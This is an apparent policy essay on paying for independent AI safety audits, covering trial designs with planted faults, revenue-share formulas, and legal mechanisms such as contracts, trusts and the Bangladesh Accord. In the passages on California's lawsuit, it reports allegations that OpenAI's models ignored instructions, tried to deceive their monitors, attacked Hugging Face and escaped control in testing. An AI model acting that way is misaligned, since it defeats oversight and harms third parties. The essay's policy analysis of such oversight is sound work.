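The most useful trial would separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays. Researchers could randomly divide audits into four groups. In two groups the developer would choose the auditor, and in the other two an administrator would assign one. Within each pair, the developer would pay the auditor directly in one group, and the money would come from a pool in the other. The fee, the auditor's access and the amount of checking would be the same in all four.

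Since there is no settled measure of a correct audit, the researchers would have to create faults they could prove existed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the employee reports it. In an AI trial, a government institute and a few of the developer's staff could disable a safeguard in a test copy of a model, or remove a required entry from a safety log. They would leave other copies and logs untouched to catch auditors who raise false alarms. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' routine work to test their competence. The trial would use such cases to test the effect of incentives as well.

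The trial would need at least two rounds, because the fear of losing a client can affect auditors only if there is a later contract to lose. It would also need many planted faults. If one change cut the share of faults that auditors failed to report from 29% to 5%, about the size of Gujarat's whole improvement, roughly 40 faults on each side of the comparison would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 190 on each side. The trial would need more faults than these figures suggest, because an auditor's results on the same model are likely to be similar.

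If five developers each released a model every two months, there would be only about 30 releases a year, so the researchers would have to plant several faults in each audit. They could also include companies that build products on frontier models, though those companies might have less to lose from a bad report. Anthropic's plan to fund different evaluators in different ways is no substitute for such a study, because Anthropic decides which evaluator gets which arrangement.

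If assigned auditors reported most of the faults even when developers paid them directly, a legislature could adopt the skilled-person model and avoid the expense of a pool. The case for a compulsory fund would be much stronger than it is now if direct payment still made assigned auditors miss more faults.

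## How large a share, and a share of what?

Even if an independent body chooses the auditor, somebody still has to decide how much the developer pays. A contract can fix the amount with a short formula:

payment = min(cap, max(floor, rate × base))

The rate is a percentage of the base. The floor is the least the developer can owe in a year, and the cap is the most.

Anthropic's growth shows why a floor matters. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), the company's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, up 1,089% on the year before, which implies about $386 million for 2024. A rate of 0.05% would have raised $193,000 for 2024, less than the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates, although Anthropic was already training some of the world's most capable models. A $2 million floor would have raised the contribution to $2 million. For 2025 the same rate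 would have raised $2.3 million, so the floor would not have applied. A $50 million cap would apply only once revenue passed $100 billion a year.

### Comparing the bases

| Base | Who can check it | How it moves | How a company could shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | Its financial auditor | With sales and prices | Report sales after resellers' fees |
| AI revenue only | Its financial auditor, if the accounts separate AI sales | With AI sales and the way the company divides up bundles | Assign more of a bundle's price to the other products |
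| Licence income | Either party to the licence | With a few large contracts | Charge for usage, or license the model in return for something other than money |
| Profit | Its financial auditor, once the contract picks a measure | Sharply, and often below zero | Spend more on growth |
| Capital spending | Its financial auditor | In bursts, as it builds data centres | Rent computing |
| Shares | Anyone with the share register and a market price | With the share price | Issue new shares, which dilutes a fixed number |
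| Cost of the audits | Whoever sees the auditors' invoices and timesheets | With releases and incidents | Narrow the scope, or call a new model a minor update |

Gross revenue is the easiest base to check because accountants already audit it, but the contract has to define it as revenue in the accounts, not a run rate. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annual revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, according to Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. The company's accounts show $13.07 billion, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Friar's figure was probably a run rate, since monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by the end of the year. A 1% pledge would have been worth $131 million based on the accounts and over $200 million based on Friar's figure.

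Outsiders can make that comparison only because somebody leaked OpenAI's accounts. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published them first and reports the Financial Times verified them. A fund that relies on an unlisted company's revenue therefore needs a contractual right to see the company's accounts.

Counting only AI revenue would be fairer to a company like Google, which sells many other things, but someone has to decide which revenue qualifies. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would start showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users. The contract should count that income because the model attracts the audience, even though advertisers are paying for attention rather than for the model.

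Licence income is a much weaker base. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032, and a person familiar with Microsoft's position described its access as "royalty-free" in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). A charge on licence fees might therefore collect nothing from one of the most valuable licences in the industry. It could also miss most of Anthropic's sales, because its customers pay for metered tokens or monthly subscriptions.

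Profit is an even worse base, because it depends heavily on how it is measured. Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion. Without the adjustments, it had an operating loss of $693 million, and its net loss was $80.7 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the net loss came from revaluing notes that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. A share of net profit would have paid auditors nothing even without this charge, but investors' optimism alone can lower net profit by tens of billions of dollars.

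Ordinary business decisions can also eliminate operating profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. The company said a primary cause was $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

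Capital spending, the base that Koivula and Tlaie prefer, covers even a model that a company trains but never sells. But developers rent much of their computing. Friar said that OpenAI keeps a "light" balance sheet by forming partnerships instead of owning assets, and $10.59 billion of its research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. Anthropic has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. A contract that counted only the equipment a developer bought could miss most of this.

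A better version would count all spending on computing, whether the developer owns or rents the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. A charge on computing would therefore cover much activity that produces no sales. The charge should not single out computing used for development, because Anthropic runs all its capacity as a shared resource and does not disclose how it splits the cost.

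Shares are easy to price once a company is listed, but the price can change quickly. Potential investors thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, and some were considering $1.1 trillion a month later, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At those valuations, a 5% stake would have fallen from $100 billion to $55 billion. The contract also has to specify which shares the percentage is based on. At the end of the first day's trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, which put 5% at about $65 billion. Including the new shares that people had a right to receive, it was worth $1.8 trillion, which put 5% at $90 billion.

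### Terms a contract has to define

Resale through cloud providers probably involves the most money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $30, the share set aside for audits could be calculated on $100 or $70.

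Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and treats the fee as a cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that this inflates its figures relative to companies that report the smaller amount. Two developers with identical sales could therefore owe different sums at the same rate. Anthropic's fees to cloud providers and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year, and deducting just that increase would shrink its first-half revenue base by about a sixth. The contract should use the price the final customer pays, whichever accounting method the developer uses.

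Affiliates are companies under common ownership or control. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a subsidiary for $10 million, and the subsidiary sells access to the public for $1 billion. A contract that covered only the developer's revenue would apply to just the $10 million. Contracts usually avoid this by counting every affiliate's sales to outsiders and ignoring sales within the group.

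The contract needs a rule for dividing the price of bundled products. If a company sells an AI assistant for $20 a month, office software for $20 and the two together for $30, the assistant's fair share is $15, half the bundle price. Accountants already divide bundles this way. When a company doesn't sell the assistant separately, it has to estimate a price, and a low estimate would reduce its payment. The contract could prevent this by setting a minimum fraction of the bundle price that counts as AI revenue.

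Computing credits can distort both the revenue base and the payment to auditors. A developer might license its model to a cloud provider for $50 million of computing and no cash, so the contract should count those credits as revenue at their market value. A developer might also pay auditors in credits for its own models, which can cost it much less than their list price. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion. At that margin, credits with a list price of $1 million would cost it roughly $150,000 to honour. Auditors need tokens for their tests, but the contract should value them at what they cost the developer and require the rest of the payment in cash.

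Refunds should reduce the base only after the developer has paid them. If it refunded $100 million in January for December sales, its next payment at 0.05% would fall by $50,000. The fund shouldn't have to return cash, since it may already have spent the money on an audit.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may earn its developer no licence fees. OpenAI gained the right to release some open-weight models under an agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced. Other companies may charge customers to run such a model, but a percentage of the developer's revenue would not include what those companies earn. The developer also cannot recall the model if an auditor later finds a serious fault, so an audit before release matters more than usual. A fixed fee for each open-weight release would pay for that audit.

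### What Anthropic would owe

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the revenue in Anthropic's prospectus as $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. American companies must include audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but quarterly figures are normally unaudited.

Anthropic gets so much of its computing through contracts with suppliers that there is no good capital spending figure to use. The closest substitute is its compute and infrastructure expenses, which came to about $19 billion over the nine months, including $10 billion in the third quarter.

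| Base | Amount | At 0.05% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $2.3 million | $46 million |
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $16.6 million | $332 million |
| Third-quarter revenue times four (an unaudited run rate) | $67.8 billion | $33.9 million | $678 million |
| Compute and infrastructure expenses, January to September 2026 | About $19 billion | $9.5 million | $190 million |

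At 0.05% of revenue, Anthropic would have contributed about $16 million in nine months, enough for about 16 audits at $1 million each. A developer that released a model every two months would need four or five audits in that time, leaving around $12 million for monitoring between releases and the fund's other costs. The $16 million is also comparable to the $10 million to $23 million a year that an organisation of METR's size would need at AVERI's cost per person.

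Anthropic already plans to spend $200 million a year on evaluation capacity with Accenture, which is about 0.3% of the run rate in the table, or six times the 0.05% rate. A contribution of 0.05% would therefore be affordable, but a developer would find it harder to accept giving up control of the money.

A 1% rate would raise more than auditors could use now. Based on the nine-month figures, Anthropic alone would contribute about $440 million a year, enough to fund more than 900 people at AVERI's cost per person. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred specialists in January. Until the profession grows, much of the money would go unspent or push up salaries.

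The cost estimates could easily be wrong, but a much higher cost would still not justify 1%. If each audit cost $10 million instead of $1 million, six a year would cost $60 million, or about 0.09% of Anthropic's run rate. A smaller developer would need a higher rate for the same work. Six audits at $1 million each would take 0.6% of a company's revenue if it made $1 billion a year.

Koivula and Tlaie use a different benchmark, the average audit fee at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They noted that 0.05% of total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion falls in the same range as that fee. The comparison is a reasonable test of what large companies can afford but a poor guide to what a safety audit costs, because financial auditors have settled standards and AI auditors do not yet. These figures are also too high for some companies, since their total capital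 spending includes projects unrelated to general-purpose AI.

### The share OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI already pays Microsoft, its largest shareholder, 20% of what it earns from selling its products, including sales through rival cloud providers, according to an unnamed source cited by The Irish Times. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue, that rate would come to about $2.6 billion, or 400 times the $6.5 million from an audit share of 0.05%. Since OpenAI has to calculate a share for Microsoft, calculating one for audits is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

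Microsoft and OpenAI have had more trouble agreeing on when the payments should end. Under the October 2025 agreement, the payments were to last until a panel of experts verified that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Billions of dollars would have depended on a judgment about a disputed concept. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that payments would continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. An audit contract should likewise end on a fixed date rather than when somebody decides that a model is safe.

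The cap may matter more than the rate. Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* relays a report by The Information, based on one source, that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales and owe nothing on later sales. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* cites an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. If that is right, OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without a cap, and the effective rate has fallen from 20% to under 6%, although the stated rate is unchanged, as Quartz (2026) reported.

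One of The Irish Times' sources thought the cap would probably be annual, but Microsoft's phrase "total cap" and The Information's figure both suggest a lifetime cap on all payments. An annual cap would be much better for an audit fund, because under a lifetime cap a fast-growing developer could reach the limit in two or three years and go on releasing models that the fund had no money to audit.

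The public can't tell how much Microsoft receives from its revenue share with OpenAI. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft's annual report gives a single figure, $24.1 billion, for revenue from all its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That figure includes the revenue share, but the rate and OpenAI's reported sales suggest that most of it comes from something else, probably cloud computing. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year. Microsoft can easily wait for its money, but a small evaluator would need a contract with fixed payment dates and interest on late payments.

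Microsoft's announcement does not define revenue or describe how Microsoft checks it. When OpenAI's products ran only on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft could compare OpenAI's payments with the usage on its own machines. It can't see sales through Amazon or Google in the same way, so it now has to rely more on OpenAI's records.

### Inspecting the books

Licence contracts usually deal with this problem by letting the payee send an independent accountant to inspect the payer's books, typically no more than once a year and after a few weeks' notice. The payer must keep its sales records for several years. The accountant signs a confidentiality agreement and tells the payee only whether the payments were correct and how large any error was, so the payee never sees the payer's customer list.

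If the payments were too low, the payer owes the difference with interest. It normally also has to pay for the inspection if the shortfall exceeds a set threshold, often 5% of what it owed.

Suppose a developer reports $10 billion of revenue and pays a fund 0.05% of it, or $5 million. The accountant then finds that the developer left out $1 billion of sales by an affiliate. The developer owes another $500,000, and because that is 9% of the correct payment, it also pays the accountant's bill.

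This clause works better for Microsoft than it would for an audit fund. If OpenAI left out $1 billion of sales, Microsoft would lose $200 million at a 20% rate, which would justify a very expensive inspection. A fund collecting 0.05% would recover the cost of a $200,000 inspection only if it found $400 million of missing sales, or if the shortfall passed the threshold that shifts the cost to the developer. A fund should therefore ask the developer's financial auditor to certify the base every year and save its own inspections for suspicious cases.

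The right to inspect should belong to the fund administrator. A safety auditor that accused a developer of underpaying would start a commercial dispute with a company whose cooperation it needs for the audit.

### A percentage or the cost of the work?

A percentage of revenue gives auditors a predictable income without a yearly argument over how much testing is necessary. But revenue can change without a matching change in the need for audits. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was seven times its revenue for the whole of 2025, but the company almost certainly did not release seven times as many models.

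Revenue can also fall without any drop in the need for audits. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage increased as a result. More usage creates more opportunities for misuse, but lower prices could leave auditors with less money. An auditor's budget also shrinks if it finds a fault and the developer loses sales by delaying a release to fix it.

Cost recovery avoids these problems because the developer pays for the work auditors do. Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, so the cost could rise sharply in a year with many releases or incidents. A percentage would cover that increase only if the fund had saved enough in quieter years.

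But under cost recovery, the auditor and developer can dispute the budget for any part of the audit. The auditor may want six weeks to test a model's safeguards, while the developer argues that three would be enough. Each has a financial interest in its answer, and the published cost estimates are too uncertain to settle the dispute. The developer can also benefit from the delay if the release date arrives before the auditor has a budget.

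As a compromise, an administrator could set a total budget for the year's audits and divide it among developers in proportion to their revenue. A developer with half the industry's revenue would pay $30 million of a $60 million budget. The total would not change if every company's sales doubled. A company with high sales and few new models would still subsidise one with low sales and frequent releases.

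A fairer arrangement would have each developer pay for its own routine audits and use a percentage of revenue only for shared expenses, such as training auditors, developing tests and keeping a reserve for incidents. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, six audits at $1 million each plus 0.02% of revenue for shared expenses would total about $20 million a year. If its revenue halved, its contribution to shared expenses would fall from about $14 million to $7 million, but the six audits would still be fully funded.

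## Can a private promise be enforced?

A formula can set how much a developer owes, but someone also needs the legal power to collect it. Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few valuable companies. The table lists six legal forms a developer could use to offer auditors a firmer commitment, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest as American law generally treats them.

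| Form | Who can sue | What a court or arbitrator can order | How the company can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Usually nobody, unless the statement was deceptive | Penalties or refunds for the deception, but rarely the promised payment | Issue a new statement |
| Board policy | Stockholders, in rare cases | A remedy for serious misconduct by directors | Hold a board vote |
| Company charter | Stockholders | A halt to acts that break the charter | Amend it, with the votes of the board and stockholders |
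| Contract | The parties, and outsiders to whom they clearly gave rights | Payment with interest, and sometimes performance of other duties | Wait for it to expire, use a termination clause or get the other side's consent |
| Irrevocable trust | The trustees, and usually the beneficiaries or a named enforcer | Return of misused money, or new trustees | Stop adding money, though it cannot recover what it has paid |
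| Gift to a supervised charity | The state attorney general and the charity itself | Return of misused assets, or new directors | Stop giving, though it cannot recover past gifts |

Trusts and charities protect money that has already left the company. A contract can also cover revenue the company has not yet earned, so a lasting revenue share would need a contract even if the money ended up in a trust.

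### Statements and policies

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to step in when models misbehave, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A court could hardly enforce that phrase, which gives no amount, recipient or date. OpenAI was more specific in 2025, when it announced $25 billion of philanthropy for health and for technical solutions to AI resilience. But it did not say when it would pay the money, as *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain, points out.

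Even a precise announcement may not bind the company. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange for it. However, if a developer promised a named evaluator $5 million and the evaluator hired ten people because of it, a court might make the developer cover some of the evaluator's loss. Some courts also enforce pledges to charities on easier terms. But if the developer promised 0.05% of its revenue to "independent auditors", no particular auditor could easily show that the promise was made to it.

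A formal policy gives outsiders more to hold the company to, but the company can still rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while less careful rivals carry on, the pause may not make anyone safer.

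That argument is serious when applied to pausing but weaker when applied to paying auditors, because a pause could weaken a developer's position in the market, whereas a 0.05% share would barely affect it. Still, a company that can remove its most demanding safety commitment after reconsidering the competition can remove a payment commitment the same way, so an auditor with staff to pay should treat a policy as a description of the company's current intentions.

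### Who can sue a public benefit corporation?

A developer could make its promise harder to cancel by writing it into its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with a state. To amend the certificate, the board must propose the change and stockholders must approve it. But stockholders gain financially when the company stops paying auditors, so they are poorly suited to protect an audit budget. Anthropic's founders control a narrow majority of the votes, so other investors could not block an amendment in an ordinary vote.

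The word "charter" can also mislead. The OpenAI Charter is a published statement of principles in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the business legally. Wording can also differ from one document to another, and a tax form is a poor place to record a commitment. *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, a Business Standard article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024.

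OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Delaware law, which governs both, gives the public no right to hold them to that purpose. Directors owe no duty to outsiders just because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balanced the interests. For a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

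At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a modest investment fund could qualify to sue. An auditor could too, but it would then have a financial interest in a company it audits. A charity that had received Anthropic stock from an employee would be a better plaintiff, although a successful suit might lower the value of its shares.

A stockholder would find it harder to win a suit than to qualify to bring one. The Delaware statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it. If directors cut an audit budget from $30 million to $10 million after a proper discussion, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand, even if a stockholder could show that the public had lost something.

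### When a broken promise is deceptive

Consumer-protection law offers another way to enforce a promise, because a company may not mislead customers about something that affects what they buy. Suppose a developer claims on its subscription page that 0.05% of every payment goes to independent auditors. If it never sent the money, the claim was false and probably illegal. The law works much less well against a developer that honestly changes its mind. If it paid for two years, then stopped and corrected the page, the claim was true when most customers read it.

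The Federal Trade Commission enforces the national rule, and private citizens cannot sue under it. On 14 October 2026 the commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year after its restructuring. California's Unfair Competition Law allows suits by the state attorney general and by people who lost money or property because of an unfair practice. A subscriber who paid extra for an audited product might be able to sue under it, but an evaluator that only missed out on a share of the revenue probably could not.

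California sued OpenAI under this law on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive because it was developing models that ignored instructions, tried to deceive their monitors and attacked third parties, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. A company spokesperson said the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

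The state wants injunctions, the return of money that OpenAI gained unfairly, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost a defendant $200,000, less than the cheapest audit. If a court instead counted each of a million misled subscribers as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

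Auditors would not automatically receive any of this money. But a judge or a settlement can require a company to hire outside assessors, as happened in several Federal Trade Commission privacy cases. A deception suit could therefore lead to an audit requirement that the company's original promise did not create.

Now that Anthropic is listed, investors who bought or sold its shares could sue under securities law if it falsely told them that it had funded independent audits. They would have to show that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor, though, and an audit share of $34 million a year is tiny for a company worth over $1 trillion. A false claim that independent auditors had found no serious faults would support a stronger case. Any damages would go to the investors rather than to the unpaid auditors.

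### The Bangladesh Accord: a contract with teeth

Clothing brands have given outsiders a much better way to enforce a safety commitment. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Global brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The brands agreed to fund independent inspections in proportion to their production there, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to make their suppliers repair the faults inspectors found, and had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable.

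The unions were parties to the agreement, so they had standing to enforce it. Under its dispute clause, a complaint went first to a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award under the New York Convention, a treaty that most countries have joined.

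Two global unions, IndustriALL and UNI, began arbitrations against two brands in 2016. According to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), these were the first under the agreement. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* says the dispute was over whether the brands had made suppliers complete repairs by the deadlines and had helped make the work financially feasible. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases, and the tribunal kept the brands' names confidential.

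One brand settled in December 2017 on terms that remain secret. The other settled a month later and agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund that supports workers in supply chains, as IndustriALL announced. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). By then the brands had met all the settlement terms, as IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) confirms.

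The unions got money from companies that might otherwise have ignored them, which is more than anyone relying on a public pledge can expect. But the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the agreement, so the cases gave other signatories little guidance on what it required. The cases were also about repairs, not inspection fees. An arbitrator would probably find unpaid fees easier to judge than slow repairs, because a formula sets the amount owed.

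Delay would be a bigger problem for AI. The brands took at least a year to settle, and a developer that releases a model every two months would release six in a year. An AI contract would need a faster procedure and a way to pay auditors during the dispute.

Secrecy would also matter more for an AI developer than it did in the Bangladesh Accord arbitrations, because the developer's customers would want to know if it had stopped paying its auditors. Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* notes that the tribunal allowed only limited information about the procedure to become public. The public still cannot tell which brands the unions accused.

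A brand could leave the Bangladesh agreement by letting it expire and not signing the next one. The International Accord replaced the agreement in 2021 and kept binding arbitration. The Rana Plaza disaster and the unions' campaigning made it embarrassing for brands to refuse to sign. AI companies face no pressure quite like that over audits, though the Hugging Face attack may have created some.

The unions were good enforcers partly because they did not depend on the brands for income or access to workers. AI evaluators depend on developers for access, so the fund administrator should hold the right to sue, as well as the right to inspect the books.

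### Meta's Oversight Board: money that cannot go back

Meta announced $130 million for the Oversight Board's irrevocable trust in 2019 and later put in another $150 million. The trust may use the money only to fund, manage and oversee the board's work, according to the board's announcement of the second payment. Meta cannot take back what it has paid, even if the board criticises the company. Trustees hold the money and have a duty to protect it, and a court can make them repay anything they misuse.

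Facebook and Instagram users generally have no right to make Meta contribute more, so the Oversight Board has had to rely on new commitments from the company. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* dates the $150 million to 2022 and reports a further commitment in 2024 of at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Meta agreed to add more funding, which the board's co-chair said would be enough to secure operations through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).

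The announcement did not give an amount, and *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) describes it as undisclosed. But heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, which cites Reuters among its sources, puts it at $13 million. If that is right, the top-up would last only about five months at $30 million a year, so the board must have been planning to use savings, spend less or both.

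The board's experience is a mildly encouraging sign that a company-funded body can stay independent. In 2025 it rebuked Meta for changing its fact-checking operations, and Meta still renewed the board's funding the next year. But one renewal is limited evidence, and nobody can know what the board would have published if it hadn't needed further funding from Meta.

A trust for audits would have the same strengths and the same gap. Suppose a developer paid $30 million into an irrevocable trust for three years of audits, and the first audit was harsh. The auditors' funding for the next two years would be safe, but in the third year they would be under pressure to please the developer so that it renewed the funding. The developer could remove this pressure by endowing the trust with enough money to fund the audits from investment income. To spend $10 million a year at a 4% return, the trust would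 need $250 million, which is a lot for a young company, though a listed developer could contribute shares instead of cash.

A trust also cannot give auditors access to a company's models and records. In May 2026 Meta separately renewed its commitments to refer difficult cases to the Oversight Board and respond publicly to its recommendations. Auditors would need a similar agreement covering access.

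### OpenAI and the attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to enforce gifts to them, because the people a charity exists to help usually have no standing to sue. OpenAI came under this supervision when its founders set it up as a nonprofit. In December 2024, after learning that OpenAI planned to restructure, California's justice department wrote to remind the company that its founding documents had "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to a charitable purpose, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

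OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain argues that under that plan, only shareholders could have acted if the business grossly disregarded its mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated for months, and Delaware hired its own financial adviser. OpenAI changed its plan and left the nonprofit in control. The two officials then agreed in October 2025 not to object.

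The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Delaware secured. California's commitments, which overlap heavily with Delaware's, are in a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The business must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.

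The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a change of control or a new mission for the business. California may hire experts to review those changes, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost. This is a small working example of a developer paying for reviewers it does not choose. The arrangement covers corporate transactions, though, and neither set of commitments requires outside safety audits or reserves revenue for them.

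Only California's attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, so an evaluator or a ChatGPT user could not easily sue under it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, which makes it much harder to abandon than a company policy. *Not For Private Gain* says that attorneys general can also enforce the nonprofit directors' own duties, for example if the safety committee allows a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

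The agreement still has a weakness, because several of its protections last only while the nonprofit holds a special class of stock, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give that stock up. Nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the board of the business, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. California would probably get notice first, since giving up the stock would reduce the nonprofit's control, but notice would not give the state a veto. The attorney general would have three weeks to decide whether to go to court.

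OpenAI has met at least one of the deadlines. It had a year to ensure that a second director served only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The *Report Card* grades this as meeting the minimum requirement but missing its intent, which seems fair given how much the boards overlap.

The Hugging Face attack led California and Delaware to scrutinize OpenAI again. California opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the start of October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware has also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). California's November lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the business as defendants.

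According to International Business Times UK, the two claims in that suit are unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the memorandum. California could bring them against a developer that had never signed any agreement. Signing did not protect OpenAI, because both sides reserved their rights in any other litigation. The penalties officials are now seeking come from general law, so the memorandum's main contribution so far may be the access it gives them to the company.

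An attorney general also decides whether to sue, and has reasons not to. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI has helped move California's budget from deficit to surplus, and that half of the investment went to OpenAI and Anthropic. California sued anyway, but an auditor that relied on a gift to a charity would depend on the next attorney general, whom beneficiaries normally cannot force to act.

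For an audit fund, the charity's purpose matters as much as its supervisor. If a developer gave $100 million to a charity that existed "to benefit humanity", the charity could lawfully spend all of it on medicine, whereas a charity that existed only to commission independent audits of AI systems could not. The charity's directors should also be independent of the developer, which rules out a foundation with nearly the same board as the developer.

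### Clauses for a binding revenue share

A strong commitment could combine a contract for future revenue with a trust that holds some of the money in advance. The draft below assumes a five-year agreement between a developer and a fund administrator. A guardian, an outside body that takes no money from either party, must approve any changes.

1. Payee. The developer will pay its share to the named administrator, which may spend it only on safety audits and the cost of arranging them. If the administrator closes, the guardian will name a successor. The money will never return to the developer.
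2. Payment date. The developer will pay within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and will owe interest on late payments. If it misses two payments in a row, the minimum payments for the rest of the five years fall due at once.
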